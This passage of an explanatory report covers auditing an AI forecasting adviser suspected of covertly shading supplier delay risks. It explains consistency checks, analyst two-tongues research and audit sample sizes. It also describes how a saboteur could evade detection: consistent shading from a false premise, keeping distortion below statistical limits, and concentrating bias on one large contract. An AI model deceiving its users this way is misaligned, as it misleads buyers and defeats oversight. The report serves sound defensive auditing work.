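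In their example, someone watches two fair coin tosses and keeps stating the chance that both land heads. The chance starts at 25 percent, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

| Tosses | Stated chance of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
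| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |

The four cases are equally likely, and their average movement is 0.1875. No uncertainty remains after the second toss, so the two quantities match. The equality also holds between any two earlier dates, so the forecasts don't have to end in a known outcome.

Augenblick and Rabin studied a panel of more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. They found 20 percent more movement in the forecasts than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to have the same problem on others. In a large sports betting market, price movement nearly matched the fall in uncertainty once the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

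The movement test has a narrow use against sabotage. It can detect an adviser that shades its forecast only in the week when the buyer chooses a supplier, because a sequence such as 35, 30 and 35 percent adds movement without reducing uncertainty. But if the auditor knows when the buyer decides, averaging the revisions for that week is simpler and more powerful. The movement test also checks only whether forecasts tend to return towards 50 percent, so it cannot detect any error in a revision that starts at exactly 50. A forecaster who always said 50 percent and then always rose to 75 would pass. The auditor can still split the test by a variable known in advance, such as the supplier's name. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) splits it by the strength of the evidence.

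The test also needs a lot of movement, and Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is a total of at least 3. Three four-percentage-point revisions add only about 0.005 per shipment, so the manufacturer would need roughly 600 shipments to reach that total without using outcomes. The test works only for probabilities, which have a fixed scale. If an adviser forecasts a price, the auditor can't tell whether the revisions are too erratic without knowing how uncertain the price was.

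All these tests assume that the forecaster understands roughly how the evidence arises. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) cites a result by Molavi that if the forecaster's model of the world may be wrong, correct updating rules out little more than giving weight to something the forecaster had earlier called impossible. For a shipment with a starting risk of 30 percent, almost any pattern of revisions could come from an honest adviser with a mistaken model.

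### Forecasts that cannot all be right

Logical checks need no such assumption. If the adviser had to sell bets at its stated probabilities, a ticket paying $1 if the shipment is late might cost 30 cents, and a ticket paying $1 if it is on time might cost 60. Someone who bought both would pay 90 cents and collect $1 whatever happened. Such a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. A set of forecasts allows one if and only if no probability distribution is consistent with all of them.

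Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into ten automated checks. They took questions from forecasting platforms and news articles, had a model write logically related versions, and put each version to the forecaster separately. These are four of the rules:

- **Negation:** the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.
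- **Consequence:** if one event implies another, it cannot be the more likely of the two.
- **Conjunction:** the chance that two events both happen is no greater than the chance of either, and no less than the sum of their chances minus 1.
- **Conditional:** the chance of the first event, times the chance of the second given the first, equals the chance of both.

Paleka and colleagues counted a failure when the guaranteed profit was at least as large as it would be against an adviser that gives an event a 50 percent chance and its opposite 60 percent. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on 58 percent of the platform questions and the conjunction check on 24 percent. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between violations of the conditional rule and the Brier score was 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions,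 though some of this correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

Their failure threshold is too loose to catch the sabotage in the supplier example. Suppose an adviser understates the risk of lateness as 30 percent but, when asked about arriving on time, honestly answers 65 percent. The two answers add up to 95 percent, only five points short of 100, so the pair would pass.

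Newer models allow a finer check. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities that a share's next daily return would fall in various ranges. In one particularly bad case, a model gave 40.00 percent to one range, 38.33 to the next and 81.67 to the two combined, although the first two add up to 78.33. They score inconsistency by the guaranteed profit per dollar staked in bets against the model's forecasts. This score also equals the smallest amount by which each forecast must be allowed to change to make the whole set consistent, which here is 1.1 percentage points.

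On this scale, the average score was about 0.2 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The shaded supplier forecast and its honest opposite would score 2.5 points, which would stand out in GPT-OSS-120B's answers but be hard to distinguish from Mistral's ordinary mistakes. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, so an auditor cannot assume that two similarly accurate advisers are equally consistent. The check also worked on forecasts of returns two, five and ten years ahead, whose accuracy nobody can measure yet.

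Two of their experiments with GPT-OSS-120B are relevant to running an audit. Putting all 14 questions about a share into one prompt almost eliminated the contradictions, so the manufacturer should ask related questions in separate sessions. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could increase inconsistency about tenfold. Those with the largest effects included a user's remark that their gut feeling was a 70 percent probability and the sentence "I'm feeling really optimistic about this." If the manufacturer's buyers write more warmly about one supplier than about others, an honest adviser may contradict itself more often about that supplier.

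A contradiction also doesn't show which answer is wrong. In an example from Yuan, Alur and colleagues' *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a forecaster gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least 5 percent. Changing both to 45 percent removes the contradiction. But if the right figures were 40 and 30 percent, the change makes the first forecast wrong when it had been correct.

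Their solution was to train a small model to read the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise the forecasts jointly. Applied to GPT-5.1 with web search, it reduced contradictions by 82 to 90 percent and improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent. Without the reasoning, accuracy improved by only 2.7 percent. Asking an untrained model to reconcile the forecasts removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4 percent worse. Paleka and colleagues had also found that making a forecaster pass one check did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks.

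Making an adviser's outputs more consistent helps customers but can hide evidence from auditors. If a vendor's software reconciles the supplier forecasts of 30 and 65 percent by adding 2.5 points to each, the customer sees 32.5 and 67.5. Half of the shading remains, but the contradiction that might have exposed it is gone. A customer that reconciles forecasts itself should log the originals first.

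### Analysts who speak in two tongues

An adviser can also contradict itself by giving a forecast that doesn't support its recommendation. Malmendier and Shanthikumar's *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2007, revised 2014) used such contradictions to try to separate analysts who deliberately flatter companies from those who sincerely admire them. Earlier studies of affiliated analysts had struggled to make this distinction.

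The method depends on the two kinds of advice having different audiences. Small investors tend to follow a buy rating, while large investors discount it, so an inflated rating attracts trade with little harm to the analyst's reputation. Inflating earnings forecasts does more harm because large investors pay close attention to them. Company managers also want high ratings, but just before results come out they often prefer low earnings forecasts that the company can beat. A strategic analyst should therefore combine an optimistic rating with a less optimistic forecast, while a sincere optimist should be optimistic in both.

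Malmendier and Shanthikumar measured each analyst's optimism in recommendations and in forecasts against the consensus of other analysts. Recommendation optimism is the analyst's rating, from 1 for "strong sell" to 5 for "strong buy", minus the average rating. Forecast optimism is the analyst's forecast of annual earnings per share minus the average forecast, as a percentage of the share price. The two-tongues measure is recommendation optimism minus forecast optimism, and a positive value counts as strategic distortion.

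Suppose a $50 share has an average rating of 4 and an average earnings forecast of $2.00. An analyst who rates it 5 and forecasts $1.90 has a recommendation optimism of 1 and a forecast optimism of −0.2, so the measure is 1.2. An analyst who rates it 5 and forecasts $2.50 scores 1 on both, so the measure is zero.

Their main sample contained only ratings and forecasts that the same analyst issued for the same company on the same day. It covered companies that had recently sold shares, and analysts who were affiliated with some companies and not with others. Among unaffiliated analysts, more optimistic ratings came with slightly more optimistic forecasts, though the link was not statistically significant. Among affiliated analysts, the relationship was significantly more negative, with higher ratings accompanying lower forecasts, which sincere enthusiasm does not easily explain. The affiliated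 analysts' long-term growth forecasts were also lower than other analysts', so they did not seem to be expecting a bad year followed by better ones.

The measure was positive in 56 percent of cases, which is weaker evidence of widespread strategic distortion than Malmendier and Shanthikumar take it to be. Pure noise would produce a positive value about half the time, and there is no natural way to convert between the two scales. If the optimist in the example had forecast $2.10, the measure would be 0.8 and the analyst would be classified as strategic, even though both the rating and the forecast were above average.

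Persistence is better evidence, because noise does not repeat itself. The table shows how often an analyst's next pair of outputs counted as strategic.

| Comparison | After a strategic pair | After a non-strategic pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same company, rating and forecast on the same day | 62% | 49% |
| Same company, including older ratings still in force | 75% | 34% |
| A different company | 55% | 51% |

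The gap in the second row is larger partly because an analyst who leaves a rating unchanged carries the same rating into the next comparison. Malmendier and Shanthikumar count the delay itself as a strategy. The third row matters for targeted sabotage because the habit mostly stayed with one company. An auditor who averaged over everything an analyst wrote would have missed much of it.

After a strategic pair, affiliated analysts repeated the pattern about as often as unaffiliated ones (63 percent of the time versus 61 percent). The measure may therefore detect motives that a list of banking relationships leaves out. It may also detect stable and honest quirks, such as an analyst's belief that a company's shares are cheap despite its poor earnings.

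Later researchers looked for outside evidence that the pattern reflects character or incentives. *Analysts' Legal Records, Opportunism, and Career Consequences* matched 11,298 analysts to public legal records and found that 1,234 had offences outside work, mostly minor ones such as speeding. Those analysts spoke in two tongues more often than their colleagues, even after controls for incentives. Their earnings forecasts were more accurate, so incompetence is an unlikely explanation. A speeding ticket is a crude measure of integrity, but these analysts were also 75 percent more likely to commit misconduct at work.

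Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?*, used trades by analysts' private clients instead of the analysts' forecasts. They looked for cases where an analyst publicly recommended a share while fund managers connected to that analyst sold it. Those managers were more likely to vote for the analyst in the industry's star rankings, apparently as a reward for better private information.

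The contradiction can also appear within one report. Barth, Landsman and colleagues (2024), in *Are Analyst Forecast Errors Really Kinky?*, found that analysts often changed their earnings forecasts too little while moving their ratings and target prices in the same direction, so the rest of the report helped predict the forecast error. Companies narrowly beat forecasts 2.43 times as often as they narrowly missed them, and removing the predictable error reduced this ratio to 1.49.

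### Probabilities and recommendations from an AI adviser

When an AI adviser gives both a probability and a recommendation, the auditor scores the probability, but a busy buyer may read only the recommendation. A saboteur who knows this could keep the probabilities accurate and distort the advice. Suppose the manufacturer's rule is to look for another supplier when the risk is above one third. The adviser could correctly state a 35 percent risk for the favoured supplier, pass every test against outcomes, and still recommend staying with that supplier.

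The auditor can look for this by comparing recommendations at similar stated risks. Suppose that when the adviser puts the risk between 35 and 40 percent, it recommends a second supplier in 90 percent of cases. Twenty of the favoured supplier's shipments fall in that range, so the auditor expects about 18 such recommendations, with a standard error of 1.3. If there are only 10, the shortfall is six standard errors. The test needs few records because chance variation in deliveries doesn't affect it.

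A statistically significant result can still have an honest explanation. The supplier may make a part that nobody else sells, which could account for all 10 missing recommendations. The manufacturer can reduce the ambiguity by giving the adviser its decision rule and requiring it to give a reason for any exception. For some shipments, the manufacturer should also ask for the probability and the recommendation in separate sessions, since an adviser that sees both questions can easily make its answers agree.

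A contradiction that appears only in advice about one supplier is more suspicious in a strong model than in a weak one that makes similar mistakes everywhere. Some models, for example, give an event a 60 percent probability and then refuse a bet on it at 2:1 odds, which is a good bet at that probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that such mismatches are much rarer in the most capable models.

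### Shading everything consistently

An adviser that distorts all its answers in the same way passes every test in this section. It can give the shipment a 30 percent chance of being late and a 70 percent chance of being on time, keep its forecasts five points too low as news arrives, and recommend staying with the supplier because 30 percent is below the one-third threshold for switching. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150 percent is coherent. In Malmendier and Shanthikumar's scheme, an analyst who inflates both ratings and forecasts looks like a sincere optimist.

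Keeping a lie consistent may be easier for a model than for a human, who has to remember what they said to whom. If someone trains a model to believe that a supplier has just hired more drivers, the model can reason honestly from that one false premise and reach conclusions that mostly agree. Questioning the model in separate sessions would not help an auditor, because the model would start from the same premise in each. More capable models are also more consistent in general, so they should leave fewer accidental contradictions for an auditor to find.

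To stay consistent, the saboteur must apply the false premise to forecasts of next week's deliveries as well as forecasts for five years ahead, so some of the distorted forecasts in the log can soon be checked against outcomes. But the auditor must again rely on comparing forecasts with late shipments, and that test usually misses a five-point bias in a single year's records.

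## How many records an audit needs

The manufacturer can detect an adviser that shades all its answers consistently only by comparing those answers with outcomes or an independent benchmark. A short formula that statisticians use to plan experiments gives the number of records the log must contain for either test to be reliable.

### Deriving the sample size

Suppose the auditor averages the forecast errors on *n* independent shipments from the suspected supplier. If a single error has a standard deviation of σ, the average has a standard error of σ/√*n*. If the adviser is unbiased, the average follows a bell curve centred on zero. The auditor flags the adviser when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

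A bias of size δ moves the centre of the curve from zero to δ. Eighty percent of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. To flag the biased adviser 80 percent of the time, the centre therefore has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the flagging point:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√*n*

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

- *n* is the number of independent records in the suspected context, here this supplier's shipments.
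- σ is the standard deviation of one forecast error, or how far a single outcome typically strays from an honest forecast.
- δ is the smallest bias that the auditor wants to detect reliably.
- 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, counting errors in both directions.
- 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent. For 90 percent power, it becomes 1.28.

For a yes/no event with probability *p*, σ² equals *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 at 30 percent. The shading is five points, so δ is 0.05:

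*n* = 7.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025 ≈ 660

At 100 shipments a year, that takes more than six years. An auditor who looks only for understated risk, as in the earlier table, can lower 1.96 to 1.64, which reduces the requirement to about 520 shipments. Keeping 1.96 and raising the power to 90 percent increases it to about 880. The size of the bias matters much more than either choice, because the formula divides by its square. Detecting a bias of 2.5 points would take about 2,600 shipments, or 26 years.

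### Dilution by honest records

The supplier's shipments make up 5 percent of the log, so the log must hold about 13,000 records to include 660 of them. The other 12,500 or so records add almost nothing to this test except evidence of whether the adviser has a general bias.

An auditor who has no suspect and averages all the errors needs far more. If *s* is the target share, the bias in the overall average is only *s*δ, and the formula squares it. The total number of records, *N*, is then:

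- with a known target, *N* = 7.84 σ² / (*s* δ²)
- with all records pooled, *N* = 7.84 σ² / (*s*² δ²)

The table applies both formulas to a five-point bias in forecasts near 30 percent.

| Target share | Total records, known target | Total records, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 660 | 660 |
| 50% | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 20% | 3,300 | 16,500 |
| 5% | 13,000 | 263,000 |
| 1% | 66,000 | 6.6 million |

At 2,000 records a year, the pooled test in the supplier example would need about 130 years of data. With one year's log, it could reliably detect a five-point shading only if the adviser applied it to at least 57 percent of the questions.

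Companies that run experiments on their websites face the same problem when a change affects only some visitors. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) explains that including everyone else dilutes the measured effect, so analysts restrict the comparison to visitors the change could have affected. The company knows who those visitors are, but an auditor without a suspect doesn't know which forecasts to keep.

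A more sophisticated pooled test would not help much. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, studied a similar problem, in which a model has seen an unknown share of a benchmark's questions during training. They proved that the number of questions an auditor needs grows with 1/share² whatever test the auditor uses, provided that the model's responses to seen and unseen questions overlap. For yes/no outcomes with equal forecasts, the average error already reaches this limit. An auditor can get around the limit by using the logged details of each question, such as the supplier's name, to examine contexts separately, though this requires testing many candidates.

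The same dilution can occur within one supplier's records. Over six years, the vendor will probably replace the model several times. If only a third of the supplier's forecasts come from a version that shades them, and the auditor does not know which third, the average bias falls to 1.7 points and the audit needs nine times as many shipments, about 5,900. Logging the version number helps, but it does not guarantee that the adviser stayed the same, because providers can change a model's safety filters or the way they run it without announcing a new version (Żatuchin, 2026, *The Dice Roll Method*).

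### What a benchmark saves

Most of the 660 shipments are there to average out the luck of individual deliveries, which cancels out in a comparison with a benchmark. If honest answers differ from the benchmark's with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, σ² is 0.01 instead of 0.21:

*n* = 7.84 × 0.01 / 0.0025 ≈ 32

The manufacturer would have 32 shipments from this supplier in about four months.

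This figure assumes that the benchmark is unbiased for this supplier. If honest gaps vary between suppliers by 4 points, as in the earlier example, no number of shipments is enough.

The next table shows how the number of records needed changes with the size of the bias, again with a 5 percent target share for the pooled test.

| Bias | Supplier's shipments, tested against outcomes | All records pooled, tested against outcomes | Supplier's shipments, unbiased benchmark |
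|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16,500 | 6.6 million | 780 |
| 2 points | 4,100 | 1.6 million | 200 |
| 5 points | 660 | 263,000 | 32 |
| 10 points | 165 | 66,000 | 8 |

The smallest numbers in the last column are the least trustworthy, because averages of a few records may not follow a bell curve. Shihab and colleagues checked a formula of this type in nine experiments where it gave small sample sizes and predicted 80 percent power. The actual power was between 1 and 74 percent. The formula's sample size was typically about 59 percent of the number of questions needed. Their tests concerned memorised questions, so the shortfall for supplier forecasts could be smaller or larger. They recommend simulating the exact test on data from known cases before relying on a number. The manufacturer could create artificial logs for this by subtracting five points from forecasts about other suppliers.

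The auditor can also reduce the noise in the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a version of the formula for comparing two language models on the same questions. It replaces σ² with

ω² + σ_A²/*K*_A + σ_B²/*K*_B

Here ω² is the variance of the real differences between the models across questions, σ_A² and σ_B² are the random variation in each model's answers to the same question, and *K*_A and *K*_B are the number of times each model answers it. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each model ten times instead of once lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Unlimited repeats would lower it only to about 6.6, because they don't reduce ω².

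The adviser's log contains one answer per shipment, but the manufacturer can ask the benchmark as many times as it likes. If random variation in the benchmark's answers accounts for 18 percent of the variance in the gap, averaging ten benchmark answers per shipment removes nearly all of that variation and reduces the number of shipments needed from 32 to 27. Miller advises against turning down a model's randomness setting instead, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions.

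An auditor might instead test whether the benchmark is more accurate than the adviser on this supplier's shipments. This test also needs the outcomes, and it has less power than the simple test for bias. Forecasts of 30 and 35 percent would be equally accurate if the true rate of lateness were 32.5 percent. The true rate is 35 percent, only 2.5 points from that midpoint, so comparing Brier scores would require about 2,900 shipments. Economists have a more general test of whether known circumstances predict which of two forecasters will do better, but McCracken found in simulations that its power is typically low (*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, 2020).

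Auditors who can put new questions to a model also need fewer records if they compare closely matched cases. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models make hiring, loan and university admission decisions on pairs of applications that differed in one feature. They calculate that, when testing a single feature, 1,600 pairs are enough to reliably detect a difference of 3.1 percentage points in acceptance rates. Because they tested between 30 and 190 features per model, they had to use a stricter threshold, which raised the detectable difference to about 4.6 points.

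Changing the stated ethnicity in 1,490 loan applications moved Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 6 points. The paired test result implies a standard error of about 0.8 points, while the published confidence interval implies about 1.7, apparently because it was calculated as if the two versions of each application were unrelated. Without pairing, the audit would have needed roughly four times as many applications for the same precision.

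### The noise in stock returns

The formula also applies to stock analysts' recommendations. Michaely and Womack do not report how noisy the returns in their study were, but their results imply a figure. The 18.4-point gap after a year between the underwriters' picks and the others was 2.29 standard errors, so one standard error was 18.4 / 2.29 = 8.03 points. With 112 recommendations in one group and 102 in the other, and the same standard deviation σ in both,

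8.03 = σ × √(1/112 + 1/102)

so σ is about 59 percentage points. A typical recommendation ended the year 59 points above or below its group's average.

Both groups contribute this noise, which doubles the formula. With groups of equal size, each needs

*n* = 2 × 7.84 × σ² / δ²

| Bias in one-year returns | Recommendations needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 135 |
| 10 points | 540 |
| 5 points | 2,200 |
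| 1 point | 54,000 |

A study of the original size could reliably detect only gaps of about 22 points or more, and the gap it found was 18.4. Studies with low power tend to exaggerate the effects they do detect. If the true gap had been 10 points, the study would have found a significant difference about one time in four, and each time it would have estimated the gap at 15.7 points or more. The underwriters' true bias may therefore have been well below 18.4 points.

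An AI adviser that cost its users one percentage point a year on a few favoured shares would be practically impossible to catch from returns alone. A fund with $1 billion in those shares would lose $10 million a year. Agrawal and Chen's collection of more than 110,000 recommendations would be about large enough to detect the bias, but only if each recommendation were independent evidence and the returns were equally noisy.

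The calculation also assumes, as the original study's significance tests do, that the recommendations are independent, but the 214 recommendations covered only 148 companies. Two recommendations of the same company in the same group partly repeat each other, which increases the noise. Having the same company in opposite groups reduces it, because much of the company's return cancels out when the groups are compared.

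### Why a long log can be a small sample

The formula counts independent records, and most logs contain fewer independent records than entries. In the simplest case, the manufacturer asks about one shipment 20 times and gets 20 forecasts but only one delivery to check them against. Averaging the forecasts removes the random variation between them, but if that variation is about three points, the noise in the test against outcomes falls by less than half a percent. Shihab and colleagues therefore count all of a model's answers about one item as a single observation.

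Repeating a question is more useful when the answers are the evidence, but the number of repeats needed varies widely. Żatuchin reanalysed five studies in which language models were repeatedly asked to recommend brands, and measured reliability as the share of variation in the averaged answers that came from real differences between questions. Across 250 distinct questions, one or two runs were enough to reach a reliability of 0.80. For five versions of one question about gifts, five runs gave a reliability of only 0.27, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.52.

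Żatuchin recommends a small pilot to measure the random variation between repeated runs and the variation between questions. For a reliability of 0.80, the number of repeats has to be four times the random variance divided by the variance between questions. In simulations, five runs per prompt detected even a large difference between two prompts less than 20 percent of the time, and detecting it 80 percent of the time took 15 to 25 runs. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells such audits, and the current version of the paper withdraws earlier results based on synthetic data.

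Different shipments can also share their luck, as when one port strike delays a dozen of them. The usual correction is the design effect, named after the statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*

Here *k* is the number of records in each group and *r* is the correlation between records in the same group. The effective sample size is the number of records divided by the design effect. It equals the number of records when *r* is 0 and the number of groups when *r* is 1.

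In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models judge computer code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after a series of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The study produced 8,387 measurements of how far the earlier answers shifted a model's judgement, but they covered only 63 items, or about 133 measurements each. The correlation between measurements of the same item was just 0.066, yet the design effect was still 1 + 132 × 0.066, or nearly 10. The 8,387 measurements therefore gave only as much information as about 870 independent ones.

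In that study, earlier answers in a conversation moved the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, as much as the supplier's shading does. If the manufacturer's buyers ask about a whole month's shipments in one conversation, the answers may shift together, which is another reason to use separate sessions.

Miller found a similar loss in ordinary tests of language models. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and accounting for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large. The required sample grows with the square of the standard error, so those questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

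The supplier delivers about eight shipments a month to the manufacturer. The table shows how correlation within a month affects the test against outcomes.

| Correlation within a month | Design effect | Shipments needed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 660 | 6.6 |
| 0.05 | 1.35 | 890 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1,100 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 2,000 | 20 |

Combining the logs of several customers who use the same adviser and supplier helps only modestly, because a problem at the supplier's plant delays all their orders at once. Ten customers of equal size would log 1,000 shipments a year, but with a correlation of 0.1 between shipments in the same month, the design effect would rise to about 9. Ten times as much data would therefore cut the wait only from eleven years to six. However many customers joined, each month would add at most 1/0.1 = 10 effective records.

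A benchmark helps here too, because a strike that neither forecaster foresaw does not change the gap between their forecasts. The gaps can still be correlated, for instance if only one forecaster has read that the supplier is short of drivers. If the correlation between gaps in the same month is 0.3, the audit needs about 100 shipments, or a year's worth, instead of 32.

Auditors sometimes need to count companies rather than shipments. If the manufacturer suspects that its adviser favours every supplier from one country, and it buys from three such suppliers, 10,000 shipments still provide only three examples of the pattern. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) took this into account in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, which reports an audit with 1.9 billion data points. They inserted different names into otherwise identical sentences and measured how the models'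 classifications changed. In their significance tests, they counted each of the 984 politicians and 1,200 companies once, however many sentences mentioned it. The companies span ten industries, so the finding that models penalise drug companies is based on about 120 names.

Reusing data can be just as misleading. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) test for social bias in models' internal representations. When they split one sample in five different ways and treated the results as independent, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent raised false alarms 22 to 37 percent of the time. An outside customer cannot see a model's internal representations, but the same statistics apply to an audit of its advice.

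The amount of uncertainty also depends on what the auditor wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) argues for models that separate the sources of variation in AI test results. The US standards agency NIST, in its summary of the work, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. A manufacturer seeking compensation for last year's orders has a fixed set to assess, but one deciding whether to keep the adviser wants to know about future orders, so it must also allow for the possibility that last year's orders were unusual.

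### What a clean result rules out

If 32 of the supplier's 100 shipments arrive late, the average error is two points and the adviser passes the test. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the bias runs from about −7 to +11 points, so the result is compatible with an honest adviser, with the actual five-point shading, and with shading twice as large. Hai and Li say the honest description of such a result is "underpowered", not "unbiased".

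The sample-size formula also works in reverse. With *n* targeted records, the auditor has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting any bias larger than

2.8 σ/√*n*

Smaller biases are more likely to escape. This limit falls with the square root of *n*, but the number of affected forecasts grows with *n* itself. The total distortion that can escape is therefore

*n* × 2.8 σ/√*n* = 2.8 σ√*n*

which keeps growing as the log gets longer. In the table, the totals are the expected number of late shipments missing from the forecasts. An average bias of five points over 100 shipments, for example, leaves out five.

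| Supplier's shipments | Bias limit, outcomes | Total, outcomes | Bias limit, unbiased benchmark | Total, unbiased benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.8 points | 13 | 2.8 points | 2.8 |
| 400 | 6.4 | 26 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| 1,600 | 3.2 | 51 | 0.7 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 128 | 0.28 | 28 |

Steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking files, has a similar rule. According to the review *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), someone who sends *n* images with imperfectly hidden messages will almost certainly be detected unless the total hidden content stays proportional to √*n*. A saboteur could likewise bias each forecast slightly less as the log grows and still do more total damage.

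Undetected distortion grows more slowly than the manufacturer's business, so the harm per shipment shrinks. But the limit applies to probabilities, while the harm comes from decisions, which a five-point shading changes only near the one-third threshold. A saboteur who accepts even odds of detection can replace 2.8 with 1.96. Against an unbiased benchmark, that allows a total distortion of about two late shipments in 100, which is enough to shade 39 forecasts near the threshold by five points each and change all 39 decisions.

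The limit is even less reassuring when one decision matters far more than the others. Suppose 99 of the 100 forecasts concern orders worth $10,000 each, and the last concerns a $50 million contract. The adviser is honest about the small orders, but it puts the chance of late delivery on the contract at 30 percent when its honest estimate is 70. This moves the average error by only 0.4 points, less than a tenth of a standard error. Even if the contract were delivered late, that single result would be weak evidence of sabotage.

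Weighting the errors by the money at stake does not solve the problem. If *w* is the value of each order, the effective number of records in a weighted average is

(sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²)

which here is 1.04. In financial terms, the manufacturer has a log of about one forecast.

Comparison with a benchmark would reveal this 40-point distortion, because it is four times the usual 10-point variation. A 20-point distortion would be harder to detect, because it is only twice the usual variation and about one honest forecast in 20 differs from the benchmark by at least that much. Honest advisers probably also disagree more about a large, unusual contract than about routine orders. The manufacturer would do better to pay for several independent opinions before signing such a contract than to rely on auditing the log afterwards.

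## Searching for an unknown target

The sample sizes so far are for an auditor who already suspects the right supplier. An auditor without a suspect can test many contexts separately, which avoids the dilution from pooling all the records. But each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Counting false alarms

If an auditor runs *m* tests on an honest adviser, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the expected number of false alarms is 0.05*m*. A manufacturer that runs one test for each of its 20 suppliers should expect one false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A search through 1,000 contexts would produce about 50 false alarms, so finding 50 suspicious contexts would be no evidence against the adviser.

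The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. A test's p-value is the probability that an unbiased adviser would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. With 20 suppliers, the auditor flags only p-values below 0.25 percent, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent, whether or not the tests are independent.

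The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false alarms among the flagged results. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with a limit of 0.05*k*/*m*. The auditor then finds the largest *k* whose p-value is at or below its limit, and flags that result and all those before it. With 20 suppliers, the first three limits are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 percent. If the three smallest p-values are 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70 percent, the procedure flags all three, while Bonferroni flags none. The standard version requires tests that are independent or positively related.

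*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) compared these rules in 20,000 simulated studies of a reading app. Each study measured 20 outcomes, and the app really improved three of them.

| Rule | Chance of at least one false alarm | False discovery rate | Real effects found, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58% | 22% | 2.4 |
| Bonferroni | 4% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 11% | 4% | 1.5 |

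Both corrections miss about half of the real effects. Bonferroni makes more sense for an auditor who intends to accuse someone, and Benjamini–Hochberg for one who wants a list of suppliers to investigate.

A third approach is to split the log. The auditor searches one half in any way they like, picks a few suspects, and tests only those on the other half. With 1,000 candidates, an auditor could keep the 10 most suspicious from the first half and apply Bonferroni to those in the second. Detecting a five-point bias about 80 percent of the time would then take roughly 2,700 shipments from the targeted supplier, compared with 2,000 if the auditor applied Bonferroni to the whole log. In return, the auditor doesn't have to count how many patterns they tried in the first half, which few people do honestly. The second half can be used only once, because returning to it with new suspects would be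 another search.

### The price of a search

In the sample-size formula, the Bonferroni correction changes only the 1.96, the number of standard errors needed to flag a bias. The table shows how this affects the sample size required to detect a five-point bias in forecasts near 30 percent, still with 80 percent power.

| Contexts tested | Standard errors needed | Supplier's shipments, tested against outcomes | Supplier's shipments, unbiased benchmark | Relative cost |
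|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 660 | 32 | 1 |
| 20 | 3.02 | 1,250 | 60 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 2,000 | 96 | 3.1 |
| 1 million | 5.45 | 3,300 | 160 | 5.0 |

Searching a million contexts requires only about five times as many records per context as testing one. This number grows slowly because large chance errors are extremely rare, so slightly raising the threshold for flagging a context eliminates most false alarms.

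Two thousand shipments is still a lot of data and would take 20 years to collect at 100 shipments a year. The auditor needs that many in whichever context turns out to be the target, so a log covering 1,000 suppliers would need about two million records.

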